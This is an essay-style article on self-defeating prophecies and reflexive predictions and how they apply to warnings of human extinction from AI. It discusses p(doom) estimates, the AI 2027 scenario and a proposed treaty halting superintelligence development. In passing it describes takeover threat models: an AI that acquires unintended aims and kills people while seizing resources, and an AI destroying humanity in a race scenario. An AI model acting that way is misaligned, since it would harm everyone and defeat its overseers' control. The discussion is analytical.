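# AI extinction warnings as self-defeating prophecies

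## Self-defeating prophecies and the Oedipus effect

A self-defeating prophecy is a prediction that fails because people act on it. Logicians and sociologists developed the idea long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). It matters there because some people who warn that AI may cause human extinction hope their warnings will help prevent it.

Suppose that in 2027 an AI researcher publishes a book arguing that AI will have killed everyone by 2040. Enough governments believe her that they agree on an enforced international halt to the development of more powerful AI. In 2040 people are still alive. A critic points out that her forecast was false, and she replies that it was false only because people listened. But a researcher who had simply been mistaken about AI would find herself in a very similar 2040 and could make the same reply. Whether the reply is right depends on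 what would have happened if she had kept quiet, which nobody can observe.

### Venn and Merton

The English logician John Venn described the mechanism in the nineteenth century in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, a chapter of his book *The Logic of Chance*. He was arguing against John Stuart Mill's hope that a science of human nature might one day predict a person's actions as surely as astronomy predicts the positions of the planets. Venn objected that the comparison fails once a prediction is published. Publishing the Nautical Almanack does not affect the planets, but publishing a prediction about people gives them a new motive, unless they never see it or cannot understand it, and that motive may lead them to act differently.

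Venn distinguished this problem from the dispute about fate and free will. An observer might know what people are going to do, and might even tell a few friends in private, but the difficulty begins when the people concerned hear the prediction. Venn did not think the observer could escape by allowing for the effect of the announcement, since people would react to the corrected announcement too, though he did not prove that every corrected announcement must fail. His example was Jonah, whose prophecy led the people of Nineveh to repent and so escape destruction. Venn's solution was to make a weaker, hypothetical statement, which can provide for either outcome, whereas a categorical one "is always in danger of causing its own falsification".

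The American sociologist Robert Merton took up the idea in a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", and credited Venn with the phrase "suicidal prophecies". Merton argued that public predictions about society often fail because the prediction becomes a new element in the situation and changes the course of events. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would gather in fewer hands while the mass of workers grew poorer. On Merton's account, nineteenth-century socialists spread this message and helped workers see how weak each of them was when bargaining alone with an employer. The workers organised to bargain together, which slowed the impoverishment Marx had foreseen, if it did not stop it.

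The Marx case is hard to prove. Workers had formed unions before Marx wrote, and wages rose partly for other reasons, such as growing productivity. The example works only if workers would have kept getting poorer had nobody predicted it. Socialists also urged workers to organise, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the forecast and how much from the urging. Both difficulties also apply to warnings about AI extinction.

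On this subject, Merton is better known for the opposite process. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes an imaginary Last National Bank in 1932, which is sound until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms more depositors, and the bank fails. The essay builds on the sociologist W. I. Thomas's theorem that situations people define as real are real in their consequences. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that begins as "a false definition of the situation" and leads to new behaviour that makes the false belief come true. The prophet then cites the outcome as proof that he was right all along. Merton discusses the counterpart, the suicidal prophecy, only in a footnote, where he describes it as a prophecy that changes human behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

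### What a prophecy needs in order to defeat itself

A self-fulfilling prophecy starts out false, as the depositors' belief did, and comes true because people act on it. A self-defeating prophecy would have come true if people had not acted on it, so a prediction that was wrong from the start does not qualify.

Merton's requirement that a self-fulfilling prophecy start out false can be hard to apply, and so can the matching requirement that a self-defeating prophecy start out true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. It may be impossible to say whether the crowd was peaceable to begin with, but it is easier to ask whether it would have dispersed if the police had shown restraint. Biggs therefore tests a prophecy by what would have happened if the belief had been different. Self-defeating prophecies need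 this test even more than the bank run does. An auditor could have checked the Last National Bank's books before the run and found it solvent, but nobody can check in the same way whether AI will kill everyone by 2040. Saying that the prediction "would have come true" can therefore only mean that the deaths would have followed if the researcher had not published.

That gives three conditions:

1. The event would have happened if nobody had made the prediction public.
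2. People who learned of the prediction changed their conduct because of it.
3. Their change of conduct prevented the event.

A self-defeating prophecy has to fail because people took it seriously. It isn't enough that it would have come true if nobody had made it. Suppose the engineers of the one dangerous project catch influenza at the researcher's book launch, and the project misses a deadline, loses its funding and never recovers. Everyone would have died without her prediction, but nobody acted on it, so calling it a self-defeating prophecy would stretch the term.

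None of the conditions concerns what the forecaster wanted. Merton thought people set off these processes without expecting to. Looking back on his own work in *This Week's Citation Classic*, he classed the self-fulfilling prophecy as a special type of recurrent "unanticipated consequences", and he discussed the self-defeating kind in a 1936 article whose title also refers to unanticipated consequences. An AI researcher who publishes in order to bring about a halt differs from Marx, as Merton describes him, because she is counting on the consequence.

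### Popper's Oedipus effect

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as journal articles in 1944 and 1945 and later as a book, the philosopher of science Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", whether it helps to bring the event about or to prevent it. In one of his examples, a forecaster announces that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Everyone in the market sells on the third day, so prices fall a day early and the forecast is wrong. Later writers often use the term more narrowly. Biggs lists it as another name for the self-fulfilling prophecy, as does a blog post, *The self-fulfilling prophecy and the sciences of man* (2019).

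The legend makes the narrower reading understandable. Popper explains in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, that he chose the name because the oracle played such a large part in fulfilling its own prophecy. He also meant it as a dig at psychoanalysts, who he thought overlooked the effect even though Freud admitted that analysts' theories often influenced their patients' dreams. Laius heard that his son would kill him and abandoned the baby. Oedipus, raised by foster parents he believed were his own, heard that he would kill his father and fled from them towards the father he had never met. Both men acted to escape the prophecy, so people may heed a warning and still bring about what they fear. The AI researcher's warning could do the same if her account of how powerful AI will become persuaded a government to race for it.

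For a time Popper believed that the Oedipus effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural sciences. Merton similarly held that it was unique to human affairs, noting that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. Popper later abandoned his view, having decided that an expectation often helps to produce the expected result in living things generally, down to the level of molecules. He named no cases at that point, and the 2019 blog post criticizes him for this, proposing instead that the human sciences differ because people can consciously influence a predicted outcome. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* goes further, arguing that Popper never removed the inconsistencies that the effect created for his view of science as a unity.

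Merton's comet example is also weaker now. In 2022 NASA flew a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit, so a forecast of an asteroid strike might now lead engineers to change the asteroid's path. For AI warnings, the boundary between the natural and social sciences matters less than the forecaster's own involvement in what is being forecast. *An epistemic free-riding problem?* (2004) quotes Popper on the social scientist who strives to find the truth while always "exerting a definite influence upon society". Venn had already observed that people who study human conduct are part of their own statistics. Many AI forecasters work for the companies that build the systems, or advise the governments that might regulate them, so they are more involved in what they forecast than an ordinary pollster is.

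### Reflexive predictions

Philosophers of science took up the subject under the name "reflexive predictions" and tried to define what effect a prediction must have to count as one. Roger Buck's 1963 paper "Reflexive Predictions" requires that the prediction would have had a different truth-value if it had spread differently or not at all, and that people believe it and act on it. Under George Romanos's shorter 1973 definition, which became the usual one, a prediction is reflexive if the way someone formulates or disseminates it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false.

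Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, found Romanos's account both too loose and too strict. Romanos had explained "causal factor" in terms of sufficiency, so a prediction fulfils itself when spreading it is enough, in the circumstances, to bring about the event. But spreading a rumour may be enough to ruin a bank that was going to fail that week anyway, in which case the rumour has not fulfilled itself. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined. To exclude them, Kopec required that spreading the prediction be enough to change its truth-value from what it would otherwise have been. He called these predictions strongly reflexive.

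This is still too strict when chance plays a part, as Kopec showed with an imagined election. An analyst predicts that Jones will beat Smith. Among voters who have made up their minds, Smith is ahead by nine, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. If the analyst keeps quiet, Jones wins only if all ten tosses go his way, a chance of about 0.1%. If she makes her prediction on television, eighteen people who had meant to stay at home turn out for Jones. He now leads by nine and loses only if all ten tosses go to Smith, so his chance of winning rises to about 99.9%. Smith could still win, so the broadcast is not *sufficient* to change the result, and the definition wrongly excludes this case.

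Kopec's remedy is the concept of a weakly reflexive prediction, one whose dissemination changes the probability of the predicted event. If E is the event and D is the dissemination of the prediction, the prediction is weakly self-fulfilling when P(E | D) is greater than P(E | not D), and weakly self-frustrating when it is smaller. "Weakly" is a little misleading, because the effect can be any size, as the election shows. Kopec was mainly interested in how such effects change the outcome's value as evidence for the theory behind the prediction.

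Nearly any claim about extinction from AI involves chance, so the probabilistic version fits it better, but that version no longer implies that the catastrophe would have happened without the warning. Suppose that the chance of extinction by 2040 would have been 30% without the researcher's book and is 5% with it. The book has done an enormous amount of good, but there was a 70% chance that the catastrophe would not have happened without it. If she had announced a 30% risk, everyone's survival would not contradict her. Strictly, then, the term "self-defeating prophecy" applies only to forecasts that the catastrophe *will* happen, or at least to cases where it very probably would have. The wider term "reflexive forecast" covers any forecast that changes the chance of what it forecasts. Kopec distinguished "X will win" from "there is a 90% chance that X will win" and left the second kind of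 statement for later work.

### Four cases

Merton's bank run falls outside the definition. The depositors changed their conduct because of the rumour, but the bank would have survived for years without it, and their withdrawals caused the predicted failure. If instead the bank were already insolvent, and a newspaper report that it would close within the month alarmed the regulator into supplying enough capital to keep it open, the newspaper's prediction would be self-defeating.

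A traffic forecast can meet all the conditions for a self-defeating prophecy. A radio station announces a two-hour jam on the coast road, drivers take the train, and the road is empty. The station could test the forecast's effect by withholding it on randomly chosen mornings and counting the cars. Biggs regards experiments in which researchers manipulate a belief and see whether the outcome follows as the strongest proof that beliefs can fulfil themselves. In the best-known example, researchers told teachers that certain pupils had high potential, when the pupils had in fact been chosen at random. Where experiments are impossible, he turns to natural experiments and to statistics over many cases. Extinction would happen only once, so researchers could not measure a warning's effect by withholding it at random or by comparing many cases.

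The road example also shows that whether a prediction defeats itself can depend on its wording. Suppose that only half the drivers stay away and the jam lasts forty minutes. The prediction "there will be a two-hour jam" is then false, but "there will be a jam" is true. Similarly, a halt that delayed a catastrophe from 2040 to 2060 would defeat the prediction that AI will have killed everyone by 2040, but not the prediction that AI will kill everyone.

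A prediction can also be ignored and turn out wrong. If nobody reads the researcher's book, companies go on building stronger systems, and everyone is well in 2040, then she was mistaken, and her book did not change the outcome. Other cases are less clear. A few officials may have read the book, and a company may have added a test or two. A forecaster who wants to save her reputation will be tempted to exaggerate how much these responses mattered.

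The hardest case to classify is a disaster that fails to arrive for unrelated reasons. Suppose governments read the book and set up an inspectorate with real powers, while AI methods stop improving for technical reasons that have nothing to do with the inspectors. People acted on the prediction and the predicted event did not occur, but the prophecy did not defeat itself, because the same technical limit would have stopped the same systems if the book had never been written. This is Kopec's overdetermination point in reverse, since an inspectorate that could have prevented a catastrophe has prevented nothing if none was coming. Nor would the prophecy have defeated itself if governments would have agreed on a halt anyway, after some frightening accident. To an observer in 2040, though, an active inspectorate and no catastrophe would look very much like a warning that worked.

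### Predicting and warning

So far "prediction" has covered both predicting and warning. To predict is to say that an event will happen, and the prediction is right if it does. Someone who warns draws attention to a danger in the hope that people who could do something about it will act. Astronomers predict the return of Halley's comet without warning anybody. Popper (1962) begins one lecture in *Conjectures and Refutations* with a line from the novelist Anthony Trollope about a Mr. Turnbull, who had predicted evil consequences and was now doing his best to make them come true. Turnbull is the opposite of someone who warns, because he would rather have his prediction come true than see the harm avoided.

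A single sentence can be a forecast, a warning or both, which is one reason arguments about failed warnings are hard to settle. In the 2019 blog post, a father tells his daughter that she will not pass her exam if she goes on playing so much football and does not study more. She studies and passes. The post calls this a self-defeating prophecy, but on the strict definition it is not one. The father made a conditional forecast, the same thing as Venn's hypothetical statement. He said what would happen if she did not change, and she did change, so her pass does not show that he was wrong. Had he said flatly "You will fail", her pass would have made the statement false, and one could then ask whether she would have failed without it. In another version of the story, the daughter considers the warning, chooses a career in football and fails the exam. The warning has then served part of its purpose,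 because she understood the risk when she accepted it, although it did not prevent her from failing.

Speakers often leave the condition of a warning unstated. A parent who shouts "You'll fall!" at a child on a wall means that the child will fall unless they climb down, so the parent isn't wrong if the child does. A researcher who says that AI will kill everyone may likewise mean that it will if companies carry on as they are, and a halt would not make her wrong. Or she may mean it unconditionally, because she does not believe that anyone will stop. A halt would then prove her wrong about what people would do, even if she was right about the danger of AI.

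## What AI extinction warnings claim

Most well-known warnings about AI extinction are forecasts, either conditional or unconditional. A conditional forecast might give the probability of extinction if someone builds a certain kind of AI. An unconditional forecast gives a single overall probability, so the forecaster has to guess what governments and companies will do. Other warnings are scenarios, which tell a dated story of how things might go, or simply statements that the risk deserves more attention.

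### "If anyone builds it"

The best-known conditional warning is a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The book's thesis is that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site).

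The thesis is narrower than the title because it covers only AI built with present techniques and present understanding. Suppose researchers learn how to specify an AI system's aims during a forty-year halt, then build a superintelligence that treats people well. That would disprove the title without contradicting the thesis. Soares explains why the methods matter in a podcast interview, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). Engineers today grow AI systems more than they design them. They understand the process that adjusts the billions of numbers inside a system, but not the result, so the system can end up with aims nobody intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources, and the system would kill people as a side effect of taking those resources, much as builders kill ants when they put up a skyscraper.

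Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how or when AI would cause human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares the situation to playing Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human player, although nobody can predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the outcome an "easy call" and the details, including timing, "hard calls". Soares told Bateman that superintelligence might arrive that year or take ten years, though probably not twenty.

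The thesis would be false if someone built a superintelligence with roughly today's methods and people survived. Whether that had happened could be disputed, because "remotely like" is vague and a defender could say that the techniques had changed too much to count. The thesis also sets no deadline for the deaths, although several uneventful decades alongside a superintelligence would count heavily against the reasoning. Surviving an escape by a weaker system would not refute the thesis, since Soares accepts that people might recover from some early losses of control.

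Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence. Bateman describes their demand as a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), written by four of their colleagues at MIRI, sets out what such a treaty might contain. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10^24 floating-point operations (individual additions or multiplications). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would have covered it. Nobody could keep more than sixteen top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition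 would also restrict research into better algorithms, but people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might last decades, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

These measures all aim to keep the "if" part of the thesis from coming true. If states obeyed the treaty, nobody would build a superintelligence or find out whether it would have killed everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that building it would cause everyone's death, and a halt would leave that claim untested. Their claim is stronger than "if A, then B" in textbook logic, which counts as true whenever A is false. A permanent halt would make the thesis true in that weaker sense, but it would do the same for "if anyone builds it, everyone will live to 150".

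A conditional warning can therefore be self-defeating only if people build the AI anyway and survive because of precautions the warning led them to take. The qualifications in the thesis leave little room for this, since the thesis would no longer apply to the builders if the warning had led to a much better understanding of AI. Other precautions, such as reliable off switches in data centres, could still make the warning self-defeating, but Soares doesn't expect them to work.

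Some conditional warnings are less absolute. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, wrote that if "we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expects people to lose control of it permanently. Alignment is the work of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. He added that most people could die if that loss of control happened. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) quotes both sentences. A halt would leave Christiano's claim untested as well, but a single superintelligence that stayed under control would not refute it, because he wrote about what he expects and what could happen.

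### Probabilities of doom

People in the field use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him. He wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

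In October, Soares was asked whether humans might not be around in ten years and replied, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said in a speech reported that month that there was a one-in-three chance that AI will kill humanity within ten years, according to *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), an article in the tabloid RadarOnline.

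In the remarks quoted, neither Hubinger nor Soares said what he was assuming about policy. Turner came closer by arguing, according to RadarOnline, that the outcome will depend on how AI development proceeds from here, but RadarOnline gives no separate figure for more careful development.

The older figures have the same gap, and they do not all refer to the same event. Axios attributes an estimate of 10% to 20% for human extinction to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which could mean something short of extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity, according to The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). The highest figure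 in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* is 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton has called all such numbers wild guesses, presumably including his own.

A forecast can at least specify an event and a date. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Those figures are also unconditional, so a reader cannot tell how much the low estimates reflect the technology itself and how much they reflect regulation that the forecasters expect.

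An unconditional estimate of extinction risk includes a guess about policy, even when the forecaster does not mention one. Soares believes that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. If he also puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%, he must think that someone will probably build one in that time, and that governments will probably fail to stop it with the treaty he hopes for.

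### How a halt changes the number

Let B be the event that someone builds a superintelligence with present methods in the next ten years, and D the event that AI kills everyone in that time. Then

P(D) = P(D | B) × P(B) + P(D | not B) × P(not B).

The left side is the unconditional forecast, and P(D | B) is the conditional one. Before the researcher whose book led to a halt published it, she thought there was a 70% chance that someone would build a superintelligence and a 90% chance that everyone would die if they did. Ignoring the last term, which covers weaker AI (such as AI that helps terrorists make a pathogen), her p(doom) was 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. After governments agreed on a halt, she lowered her estimate of the chance that anyone would build a superintelligence to 5%, and her p(doom) fell to 4.5%.

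The forecaster still thinks a superintelligence would have a 90% chance of killing everyone if anyone builds one. Her overall forecast of extinction should now be lower, because the halt made it unlikely that anyone will. This does not show that her original forecast of 63% was wrong when she made it. It allowed a 30% chance that nobody would build a superintelligence, and a halt was one way that could happen.

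Such a number is hard to prove false. If everyone is alive in 2036, Hubinger's forecast will not be contradicted, though Soares's will look less plausible. Survival would nearly refute Yampolskiy's 99.99% if it had a deadline that had passed, but Axios gives none. Only the forecasts near certainty can be self-defeating prophecies in the strict sense, while Hubinger's can at most be reflexive.

### Ord's two estimates

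In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the chance of one from unaligned AI at about one in ten, a figure reproduced in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through permanent collapse or permanent tyranny as well as extinction, so neither figure is an estimate of extinction alone.

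Ord explained that both estimates already assume people will take the risks more seriously as the risks grow. His estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual, with concern and spending staying where they were. He compared humanity's situation to heading for a game of Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and probably removing one before pulling the trigger. With six chambers, that makes the risk one in three under business as usual and one in six after the expected response. The one in three is only as precise as the comparison, and it covers all the risks together, so it is not a business-as-usual figure for AI.

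Ord's one in six is an unconditional forecast that already includes the response he expected, while his one in three is conditional on people doing no more than they did in 2020. Someone who mistakes the first for the second will count the response twice, and may think that a serious effort would halve the risk from one in six to one in twelve. By Ord's account, only a better response than he expected would bring the risk below one in six.

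Ord based his one in ten estimate of AI catastrophe on the view, which he took from experts, that there was roughly a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. If the catastrophe requires such AI, his estimate implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe once the AI exists. Someone who sees only an 11% chance of such AI, but a 90% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, also has a p(doom) of about 10%. Ord's figures imply that humanity would probably avoid catastrophe if such AI arrived, while the other person thinks it very probably would not.

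p(doom) can also fall for different reasons. *The Precipice Revisited*, a later talk by Ord, illustrates this with climate change. Countries have lowered the risk by cutting emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Climate scientists have also narrowed their range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That makes extreme warming less likely, but only because scientists learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. For AI, a halt would lower P(B), while good evidence that present methods produce well-behaved systems would lower P(D | B). Both would reduce p(doom), but only the evidence would count against Yudkowsky and Soares.

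### A scenario with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, from the middle of 2025. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and during 2027 they go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going because it fears a Chinese rival, and AI destroys humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pulls back and people keep control of the technology. The team wrote the first ending as its best guess and added the second to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same starting point.

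The full scenario is almost sure to be false. In an interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo called the probability of exactly this scenario "extremely small", since every added detail makes it less likely. For example, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election in the scenario, and Kokotajlo isn't confident that Vance will even run. If Vance lost, the scenario would be false, but that would be little evidence about AI. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but the members' medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was even, were somewhat later. One member, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which things move faster than in about four out of five possible futures.

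The general course of events remains to be tested: AI takes over AI research, superhuman AI follows soon after, and survival then depends on whether the people in charge slow down. A slowdown at that point would not contradict *AI 2027*, because one of its two endings describes a slowdown. An international halt agreed before AI took over the research would depart from the scenario before the choice between the two endings.

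Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues say that their goal is accuracy and that they are not recommending anything. In a footnote, they add that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They deny doing this, and write that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". This is consistent with wanting to prevent it, a wish Kokotajlo expressed in the interview when he said he hoped that the more people thought about the dangers, the more likely they would be to steer away from them.

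Kokotajlo also worried about the opposite effect, that AI companies might quote *AI 2027* to investors to raise money and go faster, or use the Chinese rival in its scenario as an excuse for cutting corners on safety. He answered that the companies would find another justification without his, and that the public needs to know where things are heading. He admitted that the worry keeps him up at night a bit.

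### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, agreeing that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The warning included no probability, date or condition, so both a person who put the risk at 1% and a person who put it at 50% could sign it.

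Humanity's survival cannot make this sentence false. To reject it, a critic has to argue that the risk is negligible or that other problems should come first. The sentence cannot be self-defeating either. If governments fully dealt with the risk, the signatories' advice would be out of date, like a "wet floor" sign after the floor has dried, but it would have been good advice. A 2025 statement went further. It is a demand, so it is neither true nor false, and in it tens of thousands of people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it will be safe.

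| Form | Example | What would make it false | Can it defeat itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Yudkowsky and Soares | Someone builds superintelligence with roughly present methods and people survive | Not through a halt, which leaves it untested |
| Unconditional, near certainty | Yampolskiy's 99.99% | Survival past the deadline, if there is one | Yes |
| Unconditional, lower probability | Hubinger's "more than 10%" | No single outcome | Not strictly, but it can lower the risk |
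| Scenario | *AI 2027* | Any wrong detail, if taken literally | Yes, for the events it depicts |
| Risk statement without a number | The 2023 sentence | The risk is negligible, or other problems matter more | No |

### What happens in the retelling

Most people meet these claims in a headline or a summary, where the form often changes. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, titled Bateman's interview with Soares "Will AI Kill Us All?" The book's thesis doesn't answer that question, because the answer depends on whether anyone builds a superintelligence. The think tank's introduction says the argument is that superintelligent AI "could destroy all humans in our lifetimes". This is weaker than the thesis because it says "could" instead of "will", and stronger because it adds a time frame, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't give. If development were halted, someone who remembered only the question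 might think Yudkowsky and Soares had been wrong.

News coverage can also reduce a numerical estimate to a mere possibility. Business Today reported Soares's "more than 50%" under a headline in which AI "could" end humanity. A 1% estimate or the 2023 sentence would justify the same headline.

Ord's forecast changed in a different way. Global Player's podcast blurb, *Toby Ord on existential risk, Donald Trump, and thinking in probabilities*, says he predicts a one-in-six chance of humanity "going completely extinct" by the end of the century. This drops collapse and tyranny from his definition, shortens his hundred years by two decades, and leaves out his allowance for humanity's response. Ord is partly responsible for the confusion. In University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, an interview on an alumni page, he describes the same estimate as the chance that "we don't get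 through the next hundred years", which most people would take to mean extinction.

Some writers have misreported Hubinger's post, though it is short enough to quote whole. L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* attributes the figure to Coxon and gives it as 10%, without the "more than". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an article criticising the use of such numbers, quotes Hubinger correctly but then restates his claim as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. His ten-year period, counted from September 2026, ends in 2036, so anyone who relies on the restatement will think the period has ended when more than half of it is left.

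## Whether one can believe a forecast and hope to prevent it

Soares has put the chance that humanity does not have another decade above 50%, and he campaigns for a treaty that would greatly reduce that chance. A critic could say that he cannot honestly do both, because if he believes his forecast, he must expect the campaign to fail.

### The charge of incoherence

The researcher in the earlier example had a p(doom) of 63% and published a book in the hope of bringing about a halt. The charge against her has four steps:

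1. Anyone who sincerely states a probability believes it.
2. She publishes the 63% in order to lower the risk.
3. So she expects the risk to be below 63% once people have read the book.
4. So she is stating a number that she expects to be wrong, which makes her insincere or makes her statement undermine itself.

Sincerity requires belief, but a probability depends on what the speaker is assuming. The father who warned his daughter that she would fail her exam unless she studied could believe his warning while hoping that she would study. The researcher's 63% could likewise be the risk if nobody responds to her book, or her overall forecast with the book's effect included. She needs to believe it in whichever sense she offers it.

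Many people who warn of extinction from AI publish in order to lower the risk. A 2024 strategy update from MIRI describes its communications work as "instrumental support for our policy objective". *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives the objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. But a statement made for a purpose can still be sincere, as when someone who believes a building is on fire shouts "Fire!" to get people out.

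The weakest step is the one from what the researcher intends to what she expects. People often try to do things without expecting to succeed. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave an example in his 1978 essay "Intending": a man presses hard on the page because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies, though he has no confidence that he is succeeding. The researcher may think that her book has only a one in twenty chance of bringing about a halt. If a halt would cut the risk to 4.5%, and the risk otherwise stays at 63%, her overall forecast is

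0.95 × 63% + 0.05 × 4.5% ≈ 60%.

She hopes for 4.5%, thinks 63% much more likely, and should give 60% if someone asks for a single number.

The charge is partly right. If the researcher prints 63% as her overall forecast, she overstates it by three points. If she thought her book had a 60% chance of bringing about a halt, her overall forecast would be about 28%, and printing 63% without explanation would be misleading. She can avoid this by saying that 63% assumes no response, or by printing the lower figure. The lower figure may need further correction, since readers may react to it differently, as Venn saw.

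### Forecasting what one will do

These calculations treat the book as already published. Some philosophers doubt that the researcher can have an overall forecast while she is still deciding whether to publish. Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that a person choosing between options cannot also assign probabilities to choosing them. One argument is that the researcher could win any bet on her own choice by choosing accordingly, so the odds she would accept are no evidence of what she believes. On this view she can only compare the risk if she publishes with the risk if she does not. Alan Hájek disagrees in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016), arguing that people often have good evidence about what they will choose and do not lose it when they start to deliberate.

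The dispute matters little to someone who writes one book, because that decision barely changes the risk, but it matters more for people who run AI companies. Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" depends partly on what Anthropic does. If Anthropic could lower the risk a lot by stopping, it would be more informative for him to give two figures, one for stopping and one for carrying on. If he thinks other companies would build the same systems anyway, the two figures will be close together and giving only one leaves out little. Yudkowsky made a similar assumption in 2022, when he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

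### What a warner may be hoping for

People who accuse a warner of "hoping to be wrong" may have any of three hopes in mind. The simplest is the hope that the catastrophe does not happen. J. P. Day's 1969 article "Hope" analyses hoping for something as wishing for it and thinking that it has some probability, however small. On Day's account, a person who puts the probability of extinction at 99.5% can still hope for survival. If she puts it at exactly 100%, she can wish for survival but cannot hope for it.

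A forecaster can hope to prevent extinction without lowering her estimate of its probability. In *How We Hope*, the philosopher Adrienne Martin describes two patients in a drug trial who want a cure equally and know that it is equally unlikely. Only one of them pins his hopes on it. Neither overestimates the small chance of a cure, but they treat it differently.

A researcher who warns of extinction may also hope that her estimate is too high and that superintelligence will be easier to control than she thinks. She can hope this while standing by her estimate, as a patient can accept a diagnosis and still hope that the laboratory mixed up the samples. But if she came to believe it, she would have to lower her estimate.

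Finally, she may hope that the warning lowers the risk. It could do so even if her estimate was exactly right when she made it, and everyone could still die, because some risk would remain. Those who call her incoherent confuse this hope with the hope that she was wrong about the danger.

### "It will happen, and I say so in order that it won't"

Suppose the researcher leaves out the numbers and says, "It will happen, and I say so in order that it won't." This resembles Moore's paradox, which the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it." That sentence could be true, since people are often unaware of the weather, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because anyone who says that it is raining presents herself as believing it.

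The researcher's sentence could also be true, if she speaks to prevent the catastrophe and fails. It is odd because she presents herself as sure of failing. People often try without much confidence, but it is hard to make sense of someone who tries to prevent what she is certain will happen. The oddness goes away if she leaves room for success, as in "It will very probably happen, and I say so to make it less likely" or "It will happen unless governments act, and I say so to make them act."

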